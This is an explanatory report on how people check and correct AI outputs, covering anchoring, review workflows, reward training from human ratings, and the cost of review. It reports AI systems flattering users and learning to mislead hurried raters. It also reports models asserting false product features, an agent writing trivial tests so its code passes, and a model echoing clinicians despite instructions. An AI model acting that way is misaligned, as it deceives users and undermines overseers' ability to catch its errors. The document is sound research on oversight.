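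Science corrections help on average, but they don't fully return readers to where they would have been without the claim. Using a slightly different method, Simmons puts the correction effect at 0.48 and the remaining influence at 0.39, which would mean that corrections undo a little over half of a claim's effect. For the typical noted post on X, that would make *k* about 0.75. However, Simmons warns against relying on averages of such different studies, and the figure doesn't account for fading.

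The pooling doesn't explain why 0.39 is so much lower than the earlier 1.14 to 1.33. At 0.39, the average person who reads a correction believes the claim less strongly than about 65% of the people who don't read one. At 1.14, that figure would be about 87%. The subject matter probably accounts for some of the gap, because people often already have views about vaccines or climate change, but not about a fictional warehouse. Chan and Albarracin also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail, which would make the published averages too high.

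The form of the correction also matters. Spearing and colleagues cite a review that found an average effect of 0.82 for corrections in general, but only 0.28 for those that mainly attacked the source's credibility. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a correction worked better when it reminded readers of the original claim. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in which short corrective replies from other users slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, though often not significantly, and had even smaller effects in the UK.

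### Corrections written by AI

Contributors to Community Notes often rate AI-written notes as more helpful than human ones, but those ratings don't measure whether a note changes readers' minds. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) measured belief. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a ChatGPT 3.5 fact-check beneath each headline, some saw human fact-checks, and some saw none.

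The human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not widen it significantly. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but only three of the true ones. It called four true headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other 13. The experiment doesn't show that people reject corrections because AI wrote them, since the AI fact-checks were also much less accurate.

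Readers often accepted wrong verdicts. When ChatGPT labelled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 percentage points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points, perhaps because readers took the uncertainty as mild support, though this result comes from only two headlines. Current models are far more accurate than ChatGPT 3.5, but there is no obvious reason to think readers have become better at spotting a wrong correction.

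Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control and an automated correction. In one study, people who were told the fact-checking system was 67% accurate went on believing the claim more if it suited their existing views, and this tendency was weaker when the stated accuracy was 97%. Advertising a high accuracy rate may therefore make people more open to unwelcome corrections, but it could also make them more willing to accept the 3% that are wrong.

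False corrections become a bigger problem when most of the original answers are right. Suppose a provider rechecks 1,000 chatbot answers after sending them, and 51 are wrong, as in Gardner's study of election questions. A program that catches 90% of the errors will correct about 46 of them. If it also rejects 20% of the right answers, as ChatGPT 3.5 did with true headlines, it will send about 190 false corrections. Cutting that rate to 1% leaves nine or ten, still about one in six of all corrections sent. Each false correction misleads somebody who had the right answer, and there will be another delay before that new error is corrected.

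## Whether the checker should see the AI's answer first

Seeing the AI's answer first may make it harder for a checker to notice an error before release. An editor who has just read "the council voted to close the library" may skim the minutes for a vote on the library and miss that the motion failed. Some researchers argue that checkers should reach their own judgement before they see the AI's because of this effect, called anchoring.

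### The case for judging first

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. Suppose an AI system looks for fractures in 100 X-rays and gets ten wrong, and a radiologist working alone would get eight of those right. If the radiologist writes down an answer before seeing the AI's, the two will disagree on those eight, and somebody can look again. If the radiologist sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it in half of the eight, their disagreement will reveal only four errors. The hospital will also think that two readers independently agreed on the other six, when on four of them the radiologist was repeating the AI.

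*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a real system that may have this problem. Officials in Catalonia use software called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. They disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Anchoring is one possible explanation, but the software may be right about the many prisoners it rates as low-risk, and officials may prefer to be cautious. Because officials never record a judgement of their own, nobody can tell how often they would have agreed without seeing the rating.

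### Ways to order the work

| Workflow | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI-first | The person sees the AI's answer along with the case, then accepts or changes it |
| Human-first with revision | The person records an answer, sees the AI's, and may change their own |
| On demand | The person works alone but can ask for the AI's answer |
| Forced wait | The AI's answer appears only after a delay, which gives the person time to think |
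| Hybrid confirmation tree | A person and the AI answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree |

Apart from AI-first, these are all forms of delayed display, though unlike a hold-back buffer they are meant to help the person judge.

The forced wait is the least demanding of these methods, because the person doesn't have to commit to anything. But they can also let the time pass without thinking about the problem. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) note in *Who Goes First?* that earlier experiments with forced waits and on-demand advice reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but made people slower.

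### When the AI is wrong

Agudo and colleagues ran two online experiments modelled on RisCanvi. In the first, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave a rating that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. The AI-first group confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave a judgement of their own. The human-first group did the same two steps in reverse order.

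In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66.2% of the human-first group judged correctly before seeing it, compared with 36.8% of the people who had already seen it. After the human-first group saw the rating, only 43.2% settled on the right answer, which was not significantly different from the AI-first group's 34.2% at the same step. Few people adopted the AI's rating outright. Of the 42 people in the human-first group who ended up wrong, 32 had moved to "medium".

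In the second experiment, 260 participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which the AI got wrong. When the statements in those three cases pointed to innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the AI's rating gave an average of 18.1, while those who had seen it gave 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, they did about equally badly. All three cases were judged correctly by 31.3% of the people who gave their own rating first and 29.5% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

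Judging before seeing the AI's answer therefore protected people's first judgement but not their final decision. An organisation that keeps only the revised answer loses most of the benefit when the AI is wrong. Agudo and colleagues suggest that another person or a committee should examine any disagreement between the checker and the AI.

Experts also move towards an AI's answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later the experts estimated the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. A standard way to measure its influence is

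weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40% has given the AI a weight of 0.5. Experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study gave it about that weight on average. In the study's main statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when images had a ten-second countdown.

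In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate moved an expert from the right side of a threshold used in genetic testing to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from wrong to right. Time pressure from a countdown didn't make the harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Even so, the AI reduced the experts' average error across all assessments from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Everyone worked alone first, so the study measures how far advice moves people but doesn't show whether it's better to see the AI's answer before or after making an estimate.

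Fogliato and colleagues had compared the two orders directly a few years earlier. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and the others 65%. Nearly all the gap came from non-urgent findings. For critical findings the figures were 67% and 65%, perhaps because the radiologists looked harder when the dog's life might depend on it.

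On the findings with the most reliable answers, the AI-first group was less accurate when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%) and more accurate when it was right (96% against 94%). Overall accuracy was almost the same (91% against 90%), and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

### People who judge first rarely change their minds

The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. When they had disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer about 5% of the time, which is low when the AI is more accurate than they are. Judging first protects people from the AI's errors partly by making them ignore its answers.

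Confidence may explain some of this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases, from 27 people, in which a person's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the AI was right. If writing down an answer makes people surer of it, a human-first workflow will tend to increase underreliance.

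Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested delayed advice in three experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer but did so in only 26.5% of trials. Compared with having the advice always on the screen, they made more mistakes when the AI was right and slightly fewer when it was wrong. The second difference was not significant, and neither was the difference in overall accuracy.

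In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but also 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

That summary leaves out the 26% of wrong AI answers where the participant had already made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Including those cases, participants ended up with the AI's wrong answer about 38% of the time, compared with 28% when they saw the advice from the start. The numbers are small, because each person saw only three wrong AI answers in each condition. But having people answer first can't expose an error they share with the AI, and shared errors are likely when both find the same photographs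 difficult.

### A trial with doctors

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested both orders on open-ended diagnosis. They gave 70 US clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The clinicians listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The human-first group answered with ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and revised those answers.

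The AI-first group scored 85% and the human-first group 82%, up from 75% before they used the AI. The three-point difference was not significant, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points, so it can't establish that the two orders are equally good. The AI-first group did 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that would matter most to a patient. The AI alone had the highest average score, though not by a significant margin.

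This is evidence against always putting the human first, but the human-first workflow had an unusual handicap because the AI received each doctor's answers along with the case. It was instructed to ignore them but apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of human-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues did this analysis after the trial, so it needs repeating, but the result fits the known tendency of language models to agree with their users.

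In the human-first group, the system may therefore have repeated the doctor's answer instead of giving a second opinion. To prevent this, the system should analyse the case without seeing the doctor's answer, and keep its analysis hidden until the doctor has finished. Having the human answer first is meant to keep the two opinions independent, but a person who tells a chatbot "I think it's pneumonia, do you agree?" loses that independence by revealing their answer.

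GPT-4 is now an old model, and the doctors worked from written cases, so they didn't have to examine a patient or decide what to ask. If the model were more accurate, ignoring its good advice would do more harm. Its errors would also be rarer, which could leave doctors less prepared for them.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that people judge cases without seeing the AI's answer. In a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and the majority answer is used.

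Let *h* be the chance that a person is right and *a* the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent, and both people are equally good, the tree's accuracy on a yes-or-no question is

*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, the sum is 0.539 + 0.113 + 0.162, or about 81%. That is higher than either the person or the AI alone, but a second person has to judge the 39% of cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

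The average combines two very different success rates. When the AI is right, the tree fails only if both people are wrong, so it succeeds 91% of the time. When the AI is wrong, the tree succeeds only if both people are right, which happens 49% of the time.

The table compares this with one person who works on the same example and can revise their answer after seeing the AI's. It uses rates from Berger and colleagues, who found that people whose own answer conflicted with the AI's switched in 34% of cases when the AI was right and in 20% when it was wrong.

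| Method | Correct when the AI is right | Correct when the AI is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 77% |
| One person who can revise | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91% | 49% | 81% |

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. They combined the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without it, and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. In 16 comparisons where the AI explained its answers, the tree did better in 11 and worse in three. Those three were all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and so made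 poor tie-breakers.

The tree could call on a second person, while the person with AI advice worked alone, so some of the tree's gain may come from the extra judgement rather than from independence. In at least two of the datasets, people answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise, so the tree was not compared only with showing the AI's answer first. Nobody in the study worked under the tree procedure, and tie-breakers who knew they were settling a dispute might behave differently.

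When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people without AI. Tie-breakers sided with the first person against a wrong AI only 47% of the time. The formula assumes that a tie-breaker is as accurate on these cases as on any others, but people and AI systems often make mistakes on the same cases.

This matters if the purpose of oversight is to catch the AI's errors. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so in 1,000 cases the tree would make about 80 more correct decisions than one person with AI advice where the AI was right, and about 27 fewer where it was wrong. That is worthwhile for a company sorting customer reviews. But if letting an AI error through does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI, the tree would do more harm than one person with AI advice.

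The problem is the vote, because the AI's own answer counts toward deciding whether the AI was wrong. In the worked example, the first person disagrees with 70% of the AI's errors, but the tie-breaker then lets 30% of those through. A safety team could instead have someone recheck the evidence after each disagreement, before anything is released. That would probably catch more errors than a quick third opinion, but it would take longer, and Berger and colleagues did not test it.

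The tree also needs answers that are easy to compare. An editor can't write a second version of every AI summary for comparison, but can note the main points of the source before reading the summary. An engineer who had listed the defects in the footbridge survey would have noticed that the cracked beam was missing from the AI's version. The experiments described here used ratings, estimates, diagnoses and yes-or-no questions, so it is uncertain how well noting the main points first would work for long texts.

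### Is following the AI a bias?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to much of this research. In the best-known anchoring experiment, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%. The wheel's number was irrelevant to the question, so its influence was clearly an error. An AI's answer usually does carry information, and Collins argues that using it isn't a bias, even when the answer is wrong.

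His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. They then reversed some of its predictions, which left it 58% accurate in the test. People who followed the AI did badly, but they were acting sensibly on what they had been told. In a second experiment, the methods that made people follow wrong advice less often also made them follow right advice less often, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

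*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British research company BIT, describes an experiment in which participants said whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a figure they knew was random, then estimated the number. Without AI, raising the random figure from 100 to 50,000 raised the median estimate by 24,000. Among people who had to consult a chatbot first, the same change raised it by only 2,000. Presumably the chatbot often gave a figure near the true one, about 9,900, and people anchored on that useful figure instead of the random one. Only 70% of the people who had to use the chatbot finished the experiment, against 94% of those without it, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

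Collins's objection also changes how to read the pathologists' weight of about 0.5. If a person and an AI make independent errors that average out to zero, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

person's error variance / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

Two equally accurate estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, their variance is four times as large, because variance is the average squared error. The AI should then get a weight of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. Rosbach and colleagues accept that 0.5 can be a rational weight. People also gave human advice a similar weight in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), where those making forecasts gave 0.55 both to a personal AI and to a human expert.

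Collins is right that following good advice isn't a bias. In the second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, however, wrong ratings made people's judgements worse while right ones brought no significant improvement. That is harder for him to explain, but the witness statements were so clear that a correct rating could add little. In the first experiment, where some statements were ambiguous, 63.2% of people who had seen the AI's ratings correctly judged both of the cases the AI had rated correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not seen the ratings.

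His argument also doesn't undermine the main reason for human-first checking, which is that a reviewer can act sensibly and still be useless as a check. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and a reviewer 80%, with independent errors and no way to tell which cases are harder. The AI will be right and the reviewer wrong in 19% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 4%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree. The final answers will be 95% correct, but the reviewer will have caught none of the AI's errors.

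If the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and somebody investigates every disagreement, the investigations will cover 23% of the cases and four-fifths of the AI's errors. The reviewer is no more accurate than before, but the organisation now uses the disagreements instead of discarding them.

### What a fair test must measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A test that counts only how often people follow wrong advice can't measure this. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a new workflow lowers these figures to 70% and 31%. Overreliance has almost halved, but only because the reviewers have become more reluctant to accept any answer. By the usual statistical measure of discrimination,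 they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI is right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 cases the reviewers would reject about 15 more wrong answers, but also 190 more right ones. That might be sensible for drug doses if a second person could quickly restore the right answers, but not for film recommendations.

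A fair test therefore needs a realistic error rate, but this makes wrong answers scarce. The AI in Agudo and colleagues' experiments was wrong a third of the time, which gave them plenty of errors to study but is far more often than a good system would be wrong. Kokje and colleagues used a real system's error rate and had too few errors for some of their comparisons. Researchers could solve this by testing many more cases. They could also add errors and adjust the results to the real rate, though people may become more suspicious when they see errors more often.

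The test should also record what people and the AI would each have answered alone. Researchers need the people's answers to tell whether the AI misled a reviewer or the reviewer would have made the same mistake anyway, and they need the AI's answers to tell whether the reviewer improved on them. Each workflow should have the same number of people, and the AI shouldn't see anyone's answer before giving its own. None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions.

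## Whether errors are visible at the time of checking

Even a careful expert will miss an error if nothing available at the time of the check could reveal it. The share of errors that a check before release catches (*s* in the rule for when to check first) therefore depends on when decisive evidence becomes available as well as on the reviewer's skill.

| When decisive evidence exists | Examples | What a check before release can do |
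|---|---|---|
| At once | Arithmetic, code with good tests, a machine-checked proof | Catch almost any error that the test covers |
| After effort | A citation, a summary of a long survey, a research result | Catch errors if somebody spends the necessary hours or days |
| Only after the outcome | Advice, forecasts | Catch false premises and bad reasoning, but not a wrong prediction |

The claims in a single answer may become checkable at different times. Suppose a chatbot tells a café owner that an oven costs £4,000 and will pay for itself within two years. The owner can check the price today, but nobody can check the second claim until the oven has been in use for some time. Probabilities are even harder to check, because if a system gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and the bill fails, the forecast may still have been sound. To find out whether the system's forecasts are reliable, someone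 has to collect many of them and see whether about 70% of the events it rated at 70% happened.

### Ratings used in training

AI companies also have people check outputs while a model is still in training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings, so that it can score far more answers than people could. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. This process rewards the kinds of answers raters liked, even when they were wrong to like them.

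Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they reward answers that look good. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), raters may mark down a correct answer they can't follow or reward a wrong one that looks convincing.

OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". A user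 who is told that quitting a job is a brilliant idea may give a thumbs-up that day and regret quitting six months later, but the training uses only the thumbs-up.

### An experiment from 2024 and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes errors harder to spot. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Their approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, while correctness barely improved.

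| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model built on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after the training as before. But the wrong answers now came with more convincing invented evidence, and the wrong programs often passed the few simple tests that the judges wrote. Errors in code are visible at once only if the tests are good, and one program passed all of a judge's tests but only 26.8% of a fuller set.

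In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious flaws in the set-up. The training software had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the question couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, but could still learn to be persuasive. When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance.

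Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic evaluation, although their paper had not mentioned it. The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human judgements. Those judgements are still good evidence that people in a hurry are bad at checking the output of a model that has learned to persuade. Whether ordinary RLHF produces such a model is much less certain. Chandna and colleagues accept that it can, and say it has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

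### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters what an answer led to before they rate it. Since waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, uses simulated ones:

1. A customer who needs a particular feature, such as an 8K television, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot has the products' details, but the customer doesn't.
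2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. A simulator works out the result, for example that the television isn't 8K.
4. A rater sees this result and compares the conversation with another one.
5. The training rewards the conversation that the rater preferred.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the rater has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. The simulator never sees the conversation, so exaggeration can't influence it. Liang and colleagues argue that the method should therefore help even when the simulator makes mistakes, because exaggerating still doesn't increase the chatbot's reward.

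The tests of simulated hindsight covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, with an AI model playing both the customer and the rater. When the ratings came immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell. Both rose when the ratings came after simulated hindsight.

They then ran a shopping study with 200 real people, half using a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half using one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and returns were the measure of regret. The benefit score was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so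 paying £800 when £600 would have been enough scored 0.75.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received almost identical first ratings, so a company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served customers better. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating had no detectable relationship to the benefit.

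But the chatbot had the product details from the start, and an auditor with the same details could have caught its false claims before release. The study is therefore better evidence for giving raters the facts than for making them wait. If nobody yet knows the outcome, such as whether a course will lead to a job, the method depends on how well the simulator can predict it.

There is less evidence from real delays. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated chatbot conversations immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Among the 71 conversations rated twice, trust ratings fell for 32 and rose for 8. One participant had relied on ChatGPT and confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, until one of them explained that it no longer applied. The fall in trust was only just significant (P = 0.045)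 and was the only significant change among five measures, so a larger study might not confirm it.

Forecasting systems can learn from real outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) stores a model's forecasts, adds the rewards once the outcomes are known, and trains on them. This improved accuracy and calibration in three open-source agents. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also reports gains from training on real outcomes. The approach suits questions whose outcomes are known within weeks. It suits pension advice poorly, because the model would be obsolete long before the outcome was known. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses evidence that arrives sooner, the user's next message. The user may complain there that the answer ignored an instruction, but can complain only about errors they have noticed.

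Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that if outcomes are rewarded, a very capable agent might get a good result through a plan nobody understands, or by tampering with the measurement. In one experiment, an AI system wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Their alternative rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, without using the actual outcome.

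The choice between judging an AI system's work in hindsight and judging it in advance depends on whether the system can more easily distort the overseer's expectations or the measured outcome. A shopping chatbot can mislead a customer but can't change a television's resolution, so hindsight seems safer. An agent that writes its own tests can influence the measured outcome, which makes it a better case for judging each step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend their method of judging steps in advance for the systems of the time, and it doesn't prevent flattery within a single answer.

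### Why trained-in errors are harder to correct

When training rewards an error, it changes the numbers inside the model that produce all its answers, so the developer can't fix the error by editing one sentence, as a publisher could. If raters reward overconfident advice about boilers, the model may become overconfident about car brakes too, and deleting the ratings afterwards would not change it back. The developer has to train the model again or return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did. Returning to an earlier version also loses any improvements in the update.

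Giving the model the right fact may not help either. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the shopping task to measure how often a chatbot claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted. When the chatbot had information that the feature was missing, it made this false claim 11.8% of the time before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The paper's tests suggest that the model could still largely identify what was true but had become less likely to report it.

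The effects can also spread to other tasks. In the hindsight study, a model trained on immediate shopping ratings did slightly worse on most measures in an unrelated test of false statements, flattery and privacy. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe a 2025 finding by Anthropic that models that learned to cheat in training became misaligned more broadly.

Rechecking with the same raters may catch few additional errors, because training has favoured the errors they tend to miss. They need evidence they didn't have the first time, or someone else has to check.

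### When experts look again

Research results are hard to check, even for specialists. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had AI agents' papers reviewed by researchers who had already spent months on the same questions. The team gave the agents the research questions behind two of these researchers' unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering and wrote complete papers, but these reviewers scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success, then concluded that no such signal could work.

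The experts overturned only the most favourable earlier verdict, an AI reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, which the agents cited in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the faults that the experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The experts were better at recognising which faults mattered most. They also had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer recognises good work or simply rejects everything.

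*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, comparing each numerical answer with an expert's solution. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. If the experts had seen Astra's answers, anchoring may have influenced them, but a derivation can be checked line by line.

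Comparing two numbers takes seconds, but checking that the reference number is right may take days. Errors in the reference solutions matter more as AI improves. Suppose an AI system gets 2% of 1,000 problems wrong, and the reference solutions are wrong on a different 4%. They will disagree on 60 problems, and the AI will be right on 40 of those. A grader who always trusted the reference solutions would mark down twice as many right answers as wrong ones. If a developer used those grades in training, the model would learn the mistakes in the reference solutions.

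The problem extends beyond one set of questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in the field.

### A second check on a set date

If decisive evidence will arrive later, an organisation can schedule a second check when it releases the output, recording the claim, what evidence would settle it, when to check and who will do it. Suppose a town uses an AI system to decide how much road salt to buy. An official can check the prices and arithmetic in October and, in April, compare the forecast with the amount of salt the town used, in time for the next order.

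The second check should come after the evidence arrives, but while someone can still act on it. Sometimes the evidence arrives too late for that, as when a council demolishes a bridge on an AI system's advice. A later check could improve only future advice, so the council would need to examine the reasoning especially carefully before the demolition.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that the advice was bad. An unusually mild winter would leave the town with spare salt even if the forecast had been sensible, so the official should also consider what anyone could have known in October. The second check should include outputs that reviewers rejected, because otherwise it will miss any good ones they blocked. Rejected outputs are sometimes difficult to check, because a bank that refuses every applicant its AI system flags, for example, will never learn which of them would have repaid.

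Corrections need checking too. If Chandra and colleagues had published their first grades, they would have reported right answers as errors. A second person should check the evidence for any correction to an important output before it replaces the original, and the organisation should keep both versions. Each update to *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark that its creators plan to keep expanding, also requires rechecking the reference derivations and keeping version records. If a correction later turns out to be wrong, people can use those records to find the results that relied on it.

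## What checking costs at scale

Reviews before release, investigations of disagreements and scheduled rechecks all take people's time, and AI systems produce far more than people can read. Suppose an AI system writes a million outputs and 1% of them are false. An automatic screen flags 90% of the false ones, but also 5% of the true ones.

| | Flagged for review | Released without review |
|---|---|---|
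| False outputs | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| True outputs | 49,500 | 940,500 |

At five minutes each, reviewing the 58,500 flagged outputs takes 4,875 hours, nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Reading every output would take 83,000 hours. True outputs outnumber false ones 99 to 1 before flagging, so only about 15% of the flagged outputs are false, and reviewers spend over half an hour for each error they catch.

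Reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. If the screen flagged 1% of true outputs instead of 5%, reviewing would take 1,575 hours. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would cut missed errors from 1,000 to 100 but hardly change the reviewing time.

The five-minute figure also holds only if one person settles each case. A Community Note needs about ten raters, and a hybrid confirmation tree requires a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

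### How queues form

A reviewer who can handle 12 items an hour might seem able to cope with 11.9. If items arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time an item spends waiting and under review is

average time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

| Items arriving per hour | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour |
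| 11.9 | 10 hours |
| 12 or more | Grows without limit |

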